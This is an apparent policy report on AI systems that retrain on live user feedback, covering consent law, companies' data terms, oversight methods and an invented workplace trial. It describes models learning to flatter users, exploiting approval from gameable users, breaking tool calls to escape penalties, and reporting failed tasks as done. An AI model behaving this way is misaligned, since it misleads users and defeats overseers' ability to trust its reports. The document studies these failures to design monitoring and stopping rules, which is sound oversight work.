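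In July 2023, four senators from both parties introduced the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023), or DETOUR Act. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill would have required online services with more than 100 million authenticated users to get users' express consent for certain behavioural research, tell users about that research, and set up independent review boards. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* lists the bill as defunct.

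The bill would have covered something like Facebook's emotional contagion study, but its effect on live learning is harder to predict. A company could have argued that retraining a model on thumbs-up ratings was product development, not behavioural research, the same argument that keeps product tests outside the research rules. The threshold would also have exempted smaller companies, however risky their products. In the U.S. Congress's previous version of the bill, the company designated the supposedly independent board, so it could have picked sympathetic reviewers.

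### Lawsuits after harm

Without a rule on consent, Americans can mostly seek legal recourse only after something goes wrong. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for different age groups and that no system can be perfect.

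The states are suing OpenAI under state consumer protection laws, according to CP24's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it's hurting kids* (2026). This helps the states because, if they can show that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, it may not matter whether a dangerous reply came from training on users' approval or from imitating internet text. Researchers have found it hard to separate those causes even with access to the models.

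The states' suits can do only so much for people who supply feedback, because a state could win without any court deciding whether OpenAI should have asked users before training on their reactions. A large penalty might still change how companies choose their training rewards, and companies have reason to take that threat seriously. Florida had already sued in June, dozens of private suits have been filed, and Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the states acted after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Any payment, however, would come long after the conversations that caused the harm.

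### What the companies' own terms allow

King and colleagues studied 28 policy documents from six US developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic alone had asked users to opt in, until it switched to an opt-out that September. OpenAI described its practices across six documents, so a customer who read only the main privacy policy would have missed some of the practices.

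| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" | Indefinitely (2025) |
| Anthropic | Yes | A privacy setting, or incognito chats | 5 years, or 30 days for users who opt out |
| Google (2025) | Yes | An opt-out, but not a clearly signposted one | 18 months by default, or 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat |
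| Meta (2025) | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta considers necessary |

The retention periods don't apply to every chat. King and colleagues found that every developer seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that ChatGPT learns from people's conversations unless they opt out. Opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, so anything the company has already used stays in the model.

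What Cursor's terms allowed in 2025 depended on a setting called Privacy Mode. When it was on, neither Cursor nor the companies whose models it used would train on a customer's code. When it was off, Cursor could train on prompts, code and what the programmer did in the editor. The setting was on by default for teams, but individual users had to switch it on. Those terms date from before SpaceX bought the company.

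### The feedback button

Rating a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override a user's opt-out from model training. OpenAI still accepts feedback from people who have opted out, and a rating covers the entire conversation, not just the rated reply. According to ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic may also train on rated chats despite an opt-out, and on chats that its safety systems flag.

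Suppose a user who has opted out discusses a divorce with a chatbot over forty messages. The chatbot gets the date of a court hearing wrong, and the user presses thumbs-down to report it. This sends the company all forty messages, though the user may think they have sent only the wrong date. Anthropic stores such conversations for up to five years, compared with 30 days for an opted-out user's other chats.

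Developers have a good reason to collect some context, since they can't tell what was wrong with a reply without seeing the question. But a button could let users send only the last exchange, or show them what they are about to share. Anthropic removes the link to the user's account before using the feedback, which gives some privacy. However, a conversation about a divorce may still identify the people in it, and removing the link could make the conversation harder to find if the user later wants it deleted.

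The opt-outs are less clear about implicit feedback. They refer to conversations and other content, and don't obviously cover actions such as copying an answer, asking for a new one or closing the window. A company could turn any of these actions into a reward signal.

### Business accounts and children

Business customers get better terms than consumers. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu or from its API, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* describes the same default for its commercial products. King and colleagues criticise this "two-tiered system", in which paying organisations automatically get the privacy that consumers have to ask for.

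The better terms that organisations get protect them more reliably than their employees. At Anthropic, the exception for feedback also applies to commercial accounts, so an employee who rates a reply about a confidential contract may make the whole chat available for training. OpenAI lets organisations that build on its models decide whether staff see a thumbs-down button in its testing tool, according to its help page on data sharing. Hiding the button prevents accidental sharing, but the employer makes that decision. An employer can also opt in to sharing more data, and neither company's default requires the employer to ask its staff.

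In 2025, AI companies had different policies on children's data. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it didn't verify ages. Microsoft did not train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI allowed users as young as 13 and didn't say whether they treated minors' data differently, so King and colleagues concluded that these companies probably trained on it by default.

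### Protection for data and protection from the model

Almost everything in these terms concerns data, as do the GDPR's right to object and California's right to deletion. They help people control whether a company may use their words and reactions, but give them no say in what the resulting model does. A user who switches off training, uses only incognito chats and never presses a feedback button has refused about as much as the terms allow. The next version of the chatbot may still flatter her because it learned to do so from other people's approval.

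Fewer protections cover the model's behaviour, and they apply under narrower conditions. In the EU, Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulation that causes significant harm, and Article 15 will require control of feedback loops, but only in high-risk systems. In the United States, consumer protection law can punish a company that misled people about a harmful product. None of these is likely to help an employee who worries that a coding assistant is making the team's software less secure.

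Data protection can also make harm harder to investigate. If a company deletes chats after 30 days, little evidence may remain when someone discovers six months later that a chatbot's advice was dangerous. The AI Office can order a company to keep relevant data, but the company may already have deleted the older chats. It would be better for companies to keep old checkpoints and a record of each change to the reward than to keep everyone's conversations for years. An investigator could then test how the model behaved without reading anybody's messages.

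The GDPR's balancing test may offer a way to connect the two kinds of protection. When regulators weigh a company's interest in training against users' rights, they can consider the trained model's likely effects on those users as well as the loss of privacy. A company would then find it easier to justify learning from accepted code suggestions than from the approval of lonely people using a companion chatbot, even if it stored both sets of data equally securely.

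## Which forms of oversight can catch harmful learning in a live system?

The law mostly governs what companies do with people's data, so users depend on other forms of oversight to protect them from what a model learns to do. Checks early in the training loop can prevent harm, but only harm that somebody has anticipated. Later checks can also find problems nobody anticipated, but by then some users have already encountered them.

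### Before training: the reward and the feedback

The easiest check is to write down what the company rewards and why. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document for this purpose. Many developers already publish model cards, which describe a finished model and its test results. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of these cards would not be enough for a system that changes in use, because a card doesn't explain why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would prove them wrong.

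In a Reward Report, designers list the measures that make up the reward and, separately, "oversight metrics" that they watch but don't train on, such as differences in performance between demographic groups. They also explain how people can contest the system's decisions, and name the events that would trigger a new review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold. A changelog records each update and the reason for it.

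Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through feedback from its users. Their questions included how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make Meta take it offline, and who could veto its operation. Cursor has answered the first question for Composer, but its account of the training does not answer the other two.

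A Reward Report might have caught Composer's habit of asking needless questions, because a reviewer could have asked what reward the model would get for making no edits. But reviewers can't ask about effects that nobody has thought of, and some of these occur outside the product. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, a Californian town where routing software has contributed to congestion by sending drivers down a shortcut. The software's performance figures leave out residents who don't use it. A company can also document a bad reward accurately and keep using it, because a report doesn't compel any change.

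Companies can also screen feedback before training on it, to remove malicious ratings, corrupted records or harmful conversations. Williams and colleagues found that some harm still gets past the screen. How a company handles the cases it catches also matters. Cursor used to discard attempts with broken tool calls, and its Composer model learned to break calls to avoid a penalty.

The same can happen with harmful advice. Take the gameable users from the earlier worked example, who approve of 90% of harmful answers and 30% of honest ones. Suppose approval earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and the screen detects a share d of harmful answers. Under the simple training rule for Tab, discarding a conversation has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. The average reward for a harmful answer is then

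0.9(1 − d) if the company discards what it detects

0.9(1 − d) − d if it gives what it detects a reward of −1

Honest answers earn a reward of 0.3. If the company discards the harmful answers that its screen detects, the screen must catch more than 67% of them for honest answers to earn more than harmful ones. If the company penalises those answers instead, catching 32% is enough. Even with penalties, training still rewards the model for finding harmful answers that the screen doesn't recognise, so someone needs to read a sample of the answers that pass.

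### Before release: tests and judgement

A company can refuse to release a checkpoint that fails a test. This works for failures the company knows how to measure, such as broken code, but less well for behaviour that appears only with certain users, like the targeting in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company compares each checkpoint with the previous one and blocks any that scores more than one percentage point lower. A decline of 0.05 points per checkpoint would pass every time, but after 100 checkpoints, or about three weeks at Composer's pace, the model would score five points lower. The company should also compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference version.

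Tests must also be able to block a release. Before the GPT-4o update in April 2025, the OpenAI safety tests that could do so mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress. Its testing therefore protected ordinary users from being misled by the model less well than it protected the public from malicious users.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations, and in some cases to try models on volunteers first. Volunteers have at least agreed to take part, but people who enjoy trying new models may be harder to mislead than other users.

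OpenAI has since acted on part of this by including sycophancy results in the safety report it published with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* names the areas in which it arranged outside assessments of the same model: long-running autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, but not sycophancy. A published score is useful, but outsiders also need to know what score would have led OpenAI to stop the release.

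Expert judgement can catch problems that nobody has written a test for, as OpenAI's testers nearly did with GPT-4o. But experts need time with a model and can't properly assess five new versions a day. They could instead compare one checkpoint a week with the reference version, without knowing which is which, so that they don't get used to gradual changes.

### After release: what to watch

After release, a company can also leave a small, randomly chosen group of users on the reference version, a frozen checkpoint, and compare them with everyone else. If the live model is gradually changing what people believe or expect, the frozen group's judgments provide an estimate of how other users would have judged things without that influence. The comparison is less reliable if the groups affect each other, as when programmers share code. The frozen model also goes out of date and has to be replaced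 occasionally. The company should keep the older versions for testing to preserve the original point of comparison.

A company should compare the two groups on something other than approval. In the worked example, harmful answers triple approval among gameable users, so a company that monitored approval by subgroup would conclude that it served these users best. Subgroup monitoring can reveal a group that the model serves badly, but the company should also investigate any group whose approval has risen unusually fast.

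Choosing the subgroups is difficult. Age and language are fairly easy to record, but the users most at risk may be those who are lonely or going through a divorce. Identifying them requires sensitive information that the company might otherwise have no reason to collect. Conversation topics or a sharp rise in use could be less precise but less intrusive indicators.

Reviewers can then read conversations that drew unusual praise. In the worked example, only about 2% of approved conversations involve harmful answers, so reviewers should concentrate on the kinds of conversation where the live model's approval has risen furthest above the frozen model's. This could expose flattery, or a chatbot that says goodbye in order to collect hearts. It could miss a false booking confirmation, which can look helpful unless the reviewer also checks the booking system. Because reviewers would be reading personal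 conversations, users should know about the review and be able to refuse it.

Some harm appears only later, so a company also needs delayed measures, such as security checks on old code and follow-up surveys after three months. Surveys can detect regret, but they will miss people who still hold a false belief they got from the model. At Composer's pace, the survey answers would also arrive about 430 checkpoints late, which makes them better for judging the training process than for finding the faulty version.

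A company can accept complaints from anyone, but a reporting channel open only to account holders excludes people such as the programmer who inherits insecure code and the family member whom a chatbot's user confronts over a delusion. Even a channel open to everyone will mostly receive complaints about visible failures.

Once a company finds a problem, it can restore an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In a live system, the company should stop the training first, because a training loop that continues during a 24-hour rollback can produce four or five more checkpoints. It then has to restore a version from before the problem began, fix the reward, and set aside the feedback on the faulty versions. Otherwise the model may learn the same habit again. Rollback doesn't help people who have already followed bad advice, and the company can contact them only if it has kept a record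 of who received which version.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so software that improves as it gets more data may need permission repeatedly. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

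In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make and to set out how they will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, including the results a version must achieve. It also asks them to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another.

For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that detects irregular heartbeats might allow retraining on recordings from new brands of watch, as long as the program still finds at least 95% of irregular rhythms in every age group when tested on recordings it has never trained on. A version that found 93% in people over 80 would fail, and the manufacturer would keep the old one. To have the program diagnose heart failure as well, the manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA.

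A chatbot company could write a similar plan. The plan might allow training that shortens answers or improves the code the model writes, but require that the updated model agree with users' false claims no more often than the frozen version does. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider has had assessed in advance.

The plan would be harder to write for a chatbot than for a heart monitor. Cardiologists can say whether a rhythm is irregular, but advisers may reasonably disagree about what to tell someone considering leaving their spouse. A heart monitor also has a stated use, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. The FDA can refuse a bad plan, but a company that adopts one voluntarily can rewrite it whenever the limits become inconvenient.

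### Oralytics, a system that learned during a trial

Medical researchers have also run live learning systems on people who consented. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. The trial recruited 79 patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, between September 2023 and July 2024, and each took part for 70 days. The university's ethics review board approved the study and its consent procedure.

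Participants used an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, an hour before they usually brushed, reinforcement learning software decided whether to send them an encouraging message. The reward depended mainly on how well they then brushed, measured in seconds, with an adjustment for the message's possible effect on later brushing. Every Sunday the software updated itself using all participants' data.

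The researchers had to register the design publicly before the trial, including the learning method, and keep improvised changes to a minimum. They therefore planned in advance for breakdowns. Every morning the software made a schedule of messages for the next 70 days and sent it to each phone, so that the phone would have something to use if contact failed. Several parts of the system did fail:

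| Fault | Participants affected | Planned fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The learning software went down, twice, for two days each time | 23 and 24 | Phones followed the last schedule they had received |
| The software could not read its database, three times | 1, 1 and 5 | Each message had a 50% chance of being sent |
| App data were missing, for six days and for two | 1 each time | The software left the data out of its update |

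The fallbacks did not cover everything. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, about 9% of the total. On another occasion, staff noticed that only a few people had any messages scheduled. The learning software was working correctly, but another program had run before it finished and sent out blank schedules.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team ranked problems as red, yellow or green. Red problems affected participants' experience or the scientific value of the data and needed immediate attention. Yellow problems interfered with learning or personalisation, and green ones needed recording so that later analysis could allow for them. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the thresholds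 the team set beforehand for too many or too few messages, and the fixed range it set for the probability of sending one.

The same monitoring paper covers MiWaves, a trial of an app for 122 young adults who used cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning software received no record of the removals. It then mixed up participants, so that one received the treatment meant for another. The developers fixed this within a day.

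These are almost all engineering failures. Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of messages, and the software could hardly have learned anything worse, because its only choice was whether to send a message. A chatbot can produce any sentence, so a company can't protect its users by limiting how often it replies. MiWaves also rewarded engagement with the app and its suggestions, although the aim was to reduce cannabis use. Checking that the software was working could not show whether rewarding engagement helped to reduce it.

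Much of the method would still work for commercial systems. A company can decide in advance what its system will do when something fails, using the frozen checkpoint in place of the stored schedule. It can rank faults by their effect on users and authorize staff to act on the most serious ones at once. Consent and independent review before the start are also possible outside medicine, at least for products that give personal advice.

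Oralytics also shows how to check claims of improvement. The software seemed to have learned that a morning message helped if the person had brushed badly, had received quite a few messages and had not opened the app the day before. The researchers simulated the trial 500 times with no such benefit built in and got similar patterns, so the result was probably due to chance. They found real learning in some other situations. A company that keeps the necessary records could run the same check before announcing that its model has learned what users want.

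### Limits for a five-hour cycle

A committee that met once a month would face about 144 new checkpoints at each meeting, so, like an ethics review board, it would have to approve the training process rather than each checkpoint. That approval would cover the tests and the results that automatically stop training. The committee would then meet when the company wants to change the process, when a test result stops training, and at regular intervals in case the limits for stopping are wrong.

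One possible limit is how far the model may move from the version the committee approved. Engineers commonly measure this as

drift = average of log(π_new / π_approved)

where π_new and π_approved are the probabilities that the new and approved models give to a reply, and the average covers replies written by the new model. A drift of 0 means that the two behave identically. But an average can again hide a small group. If the drift is 2 in conversations with 2% of users and 0 in all the others, the overall figure is only 0.04, the same as for a slight change in everybody's answers. The limit should therefore apply to separate kinds of conversation as well as to the total. It would stop large changes for the better too, which the committee could then approve.

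A company can also update its model less often. Cursor's frequent updates keep its training data current, and Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. But a company could collect feedback on one checkpoint for a week and then make a single update, as Oralytics did. The data would still come from the current model, although the model would improve more slowly. That delay is reasonable for a companion chatbot but probably unnecessary for autocomplete.

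### Who should do the overseeing?

Internal teams can see the whole system and act within minutes. But their managers want to release the product and can overrule them, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

An ethics review board is independent of the product team and knows about consent, but it mostly examines plans and may not look again for a year. Large clinical trials often add a data and safety monitoring board of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the result. This board sees the results as they accumulate, often including comparisons that it keeps from the researchers, and can recommend stopping the trial. Such a board would suit a live learning system. It could receive the comparison between the live and frozen versions, but it would need data on outcomes other than users' approval, and the company would have to agree to stop when the board advises it to.

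Worker representatives know things that neither kind of board would, such as whether staff feel free to reject a tool's suggestions, but they usually lack the technical knowledge to examine a reward. German law partly addresses this. Since 2021, it has presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert.

A newer option is to give outside assessors access to a company's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release is not enough, partly because many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls. The argument is even stronger for a live system, which has no final version to test.

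In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were getting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The following table draws on the assessors' own announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

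| Assessor | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the people and systems that control them |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
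| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

None of these descriptions singles out learning from user feedback. Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months studying whether training encourages subversion and whether anyone could detect it, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is a different problem, since a model that flatters people because they like it need not be subverting anything. METR's remit at Anthropic may be broad enough to cover learning from feedback, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged that such assessors would examine training processes as well as finished models.

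Transluce's review of OpenAI comes closest to catching harmful learning in a live system, because feedback gaming is both manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review starting in early December 2026. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from training and testing. They could find out whether OpenAI's tests would detect a model that manipulates only a few users, though the announcement doesn't commit them to this. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

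OpenAI's pilot gives much more restricted access than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce agrees that its own access doesn't reach that level. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction could matter a good deal for a reward built from user feedback, since the reasons for its design may exist mainly in the memories of the people who built it.

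Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers. A company could easily give the same reason for withholding the details of its reward. METR was at least free to disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it.

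*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. The last objection applies to any voluntary arrangement. It would be weaker if the company published its limits before training began and gave the assessors continuous access to the measurements. The assessors could then report that the model had crossed a limit without revealing how the reward works, and the company would have to explain publicly why it had not stopped training.

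## How would a well-protected workplace trial be run?

In this invented example, an insurance company in the EU with 400 office staff wants to try an AI assistant that drafts letters, summarises claims and books property inspections. The vendor proposes to retrain the assistant every week on staff's ratings and their edits to its drafts. When the company asks for participants, 300 employees join and 100 decline. The official guidance used to check the company's plan is real.

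### Does the company need live learning?

If the company only wants to know whether the assistant saves time, a survey and a fixed model that doesn't learn from staff are enough. The UK's Department for Business and Trade (2025) issued 1,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a three-month pilot, which it evaluated using usage data, diaries, interviews and observed exercises. Staff were largely satisfied, but the department found no evidence of productivity gains, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. In a separate trial, the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users.

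The insurer therefore starts by running a fixed model for six weeks. Suppose staff like it but rewrite many of its letters. A written style guide fixes most of the problem, but different teams still need different details in their claim summaries, and nobody can write down exactly which. The assistant might learn this from staff's edits, so the company now has a reason to test live learning and plans a further 12 weeks with weekly updates.

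The 18 weeks fit within the six months that Article 60 of the EU's AI Act allows for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with one possible six-month extension (Mishcon de Reya). Article 60 probably doesn't apply to this assistant, but it is a useful benchmark.

### Approval and recruitment

The insurer asks a local university's ethics review board to examine the plan, and the insurer's elected staff representatives must also agree to it. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* is a good checklist for the board. It covers whether a system is static or adaptive, whether participants' data will train it, and how researchers will watch for changes in its performance. Michigan also requires approval before researchers change how a study uses AI. In the insurer's trial, the ethics board approves the update procedure and its limits at the start, so the 12 weekly checkpoints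 don't each need a new application.

*Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the review to a project's maturity and its possible effect on people. TechInHSR's *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) explains the framework's three stages: training on human data, testing the outputs without letting them influence anyone's decisions, and real use. Live learning doesn't fit this sequence, because the assistant trains on staff feedback and affects staff's work in the same week. The insurer's board can apply the criteria for training and real use together, and require the vendor to test each checkpoint before anyone uses it.

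University rules on research with employees also affect who can run the trial. The University of Utah's *Employees as Research Participants* (2022) generally bars employees from joining a study with more than minimal risk if their direct supervisor is an investigator or reports to one. The insurer's head of claims wants to lead the trial, but most of the likely participants work under her, so a university researcher leads it instead.

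Recruitment should also be indirect. Northeastern University's *Research involving employees, colleagues, and/or subordinates* (2025) recommends using posters rather than personal invitations and having a third party handle consent. It warns that paying people in company perks may make taking part seem related to their job. The researcher therefore puts up a notice and answers questions herself, and managers don't ask anyone to join.

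Employees' agreement to join doesn't have to be the legal basis for using their data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, repeats the Board's earlier warning about consent where power is unequal. But it lets researchers who rely on another legal basis record people's agreement as an extra safeguard. The insurer uses legitimate interests as its legal basis and still lets everyone refuse.

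The draft covers only genuine scientific research, and gives the example of a start-up that works with a university, passes ethics review and publishes its results. A retailer that analyses its customers for marketing doesn't qualify. The insurer's trial falls somewhere between the two, so the insurer treats the draft as a standard to meet and doesn't claim the draft's exemptions for researchers.

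### The information sheet

The EU AI Act's *Article 61* provides much of the content. Besides the test's aims and the right to leave, it covers possible inconvenience and how to have the system's output reversed or disregarded. People also get a copy of their dated consent. UCCS's *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, adds that researchers should tell participants if their data will train future models. The insurer's sheet reads:

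> This assistant will change every week for 12 weeks as the vendor retrains it on ratings and edits from staff who agree. We want to find out whether this makes it more useful than the version you have now.
>
> Feedback includes your ratings and whether you keep, change or delete a draft. Training makes the assistant more likely to produce drafts that people rate highly and keep. It may learn to please you instead of helping you, or to hide its mistakes, and we can't predict everything it will learn, so please check anything important. If it has done something you want reversed, you can tell the trial monitor.
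>
> Managers will not see your answers below, your ratings or your conversations, but in a small team people may be able to guess. Joining, declining or leaving will not affect your pay, appraisal or job. The vendor may not use your feedback in products for other customers.
>
> You can leave at any time without giving a reason. We will stop collecting your feedback that day and delete what we have stored within a week. The assistant may keep what it learned from you until we next rebuild it, which we do every four weeks. Some indirect influence may remain after that.
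>
> Please answer each question separately. You can change your answers later.
>
> - Feedback: may we train the assistant on your ratings and edits?
> - Changing version: do you want to use the version that changes every week? Outside reviewers will read a sample of conversations to check for harm. If you say no, you will keep the present version, with the same features.
> - Study: may university researchers survey and interview you, and publish the results without your name?

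A single question should ask people to agree to both the changing version and its safety check, because nobody should use a changing version that no one is checking. Anyone who needs privacy can press a button that moves a conversation to the frozen version and keeps it out of both training and review.

Asking for each consent separately also gives the researchers better information. Of the 100 employees who refuse to supply feedback or use the changing version, 60 agree to the survey, so the researchers can ask them why they refused.

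### A frozen version that people can actually use

Employees who decline keep using the model from the first six weeks. It has the same features, support and security fixes as the changing version, and looks the same on screen. In Schaer's experiment, by contrast, users who didn't accept the new terms had to stop using the website.

The researcher also moves participants to the changing version in two random groups of 150, the first immediately and the second six weeks later. During those six weeks, she can compare similar people instead of comparing enthusiasts with sceptics. The delay protects people who declined, because a colleague who sees that someone has the frozen version can't tell whether they refused or are waiting their turn.

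Employees who use the frozen version aren't completely shielded from the changing version, because they still read summaries it wrote for their colleagues. All 400 employees can therefore report problems to the trial monitor.

### Keeping feedback from managers

An outside data custodian holds the individual ratings, and managers see only totals for the whole company. Team averages could reveal a person's rating even without names. Suppose a team of six gives an average rating of 4.0, for a total of 24. The next week one member is on holiday, the other five rate as before, and the average is 4.4, for a total of 22. Anyone who knows who was away can work out that this person's rating was 2.

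Participation rates can also reveal people's choices. If each employee independently has a 75% chance of joining, everyone on a four-person team will join 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Reporting that the whole team joined then discloses each member's decision. A minimum group size helps, but a manager who has the figures for a department of 40 and for 36 of its members can still subtract to get the figure for the other four.

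Conversations are harder to anonymize because a claim number or a turn of phrase can identify the writer, so the reviewers come from outside the company. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Research Involving Employees as Subjects* also bars researchers from letting an employee's decision about whether to take part affect performance evaluations. The insurer includes this rule in its agreement with the staff representatives so that it still applies if someone identifies an employee.

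### How many conversations should reviewers read?

If 2% of the 300 participants are gameable, that is six people. Suppose the assistant learns to flatter them, and their satisfaction rises from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale. The company's average rises by

6 × 2 / 300 = 0.04 points

If individual ratings typically vary by about one point, chance alone moves an average of 300 ratings by about 0.06 points (1/√300), which would be enough to hide the change.

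Reviewers therefore need to read conversations. If a share p of conversations is harmful and reviewers read n of them at random, the chance that they see at least one harmful conversation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Harmful share of conversations | Chance that a sample of 150 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 0.2% | 26% | 1,497 |

The 0.2% row is more realistic for this trial. Six gameable people make up 2% of participants, but most of their conversations will be about ordinary letters and claims. If one in ten of their conversations is harmful, and they use the assistant as much as everyone else, 0.2% of all conversations are harmful. With 9,000 conversations a week, that is 18 harmful ones, and a weekly sample of 150 would include none of them 74% of the time. If the problem persisted, it could take ten weekly samples to reach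 a 95% chance of including at least one.

The formula is accurate only if reviewers recognise every case of harm they see. If they recognise only half, a 2% rate is effectively 1%, and the chance of spotting at least one case in a sample of 150 conversations falls from 95% to 78%. If they can't recognise the harm at all, a larger sample doesn't help.

It also assumes that reviewers pick each conversation independently. To save effort, they might choose 15 people and read ten conversations from each. Even if every conversation with the six gameable people were harmful, the chance that the 15 included any of them would be only 27%.

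Reading 1,500 conversations a week at five minutes each would take 125 hours, or about three full-time reviewers. Targeted review takes much less time. Suppose software flags 5% of the week's conversations, or 450, because the assistant's account doesn't match the booking records or someone's ratings have suddenly jumped. If these include 12 of the 18 harmful conversations, 2.7% of the flagged conversations are harmful, and reading about 110 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

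Targeted review mainly finds the kinds of harm that people have anticipated, because somebody has to decide what to flag. The insurer pays for review of 150 random conversations and 110 flagged ones each week.

### Stopping the trial

The company sets its stopping rules before training begins, while nobody yet has good results to defend.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| In one week, the assistant reports failed tasks as done in more than 1% of tasks | Stop training and return everyone to the frozen version the same day |
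| Reviewers confirm one case of serious harm | The same |
| A new checkpoint agrees with false statements at least 2 percentage points more often than the frozen version | Do not release it |
| A manager obtains an individual's feedback | Stop collecting feedback and tell the people affected |
| 30 participants leave within two weeks | Pause training and ask them why, through the researcher |
| The 12 weeks end | Stop, unless the ethics board and staff representatives approve an extension |

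Any one of four people can suspend the trial: the vendor's engineer on duty, the company's project manager, the chair of the staff representatives, or an outside monitor from the university. It can restart only if both the monitor and the staff representatives agree. Giving four people the power to suspend the trial makes a mistaken stop more likely, but a mistaken stop does little harm because everyone can keep working with the frozen version.

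Hosseini and colleagues use sixteen conditions for workplace experiments, one of which is clear responsibility for stopping the experiment. Article 60 requires the people overseeing a test to have suitable training and the authority to act, and the provider to have a procedure for promptly recalling the system.

### When somebody withdraws

Suppose Ben leaves the trial in week 6 of the live phase. The software stops collecting his feedback that day. Within a week, the custodian deletes his stored ratings and edits and sends him confirmation. He chooses to return to the frozen version, though he could have kept the changing one.

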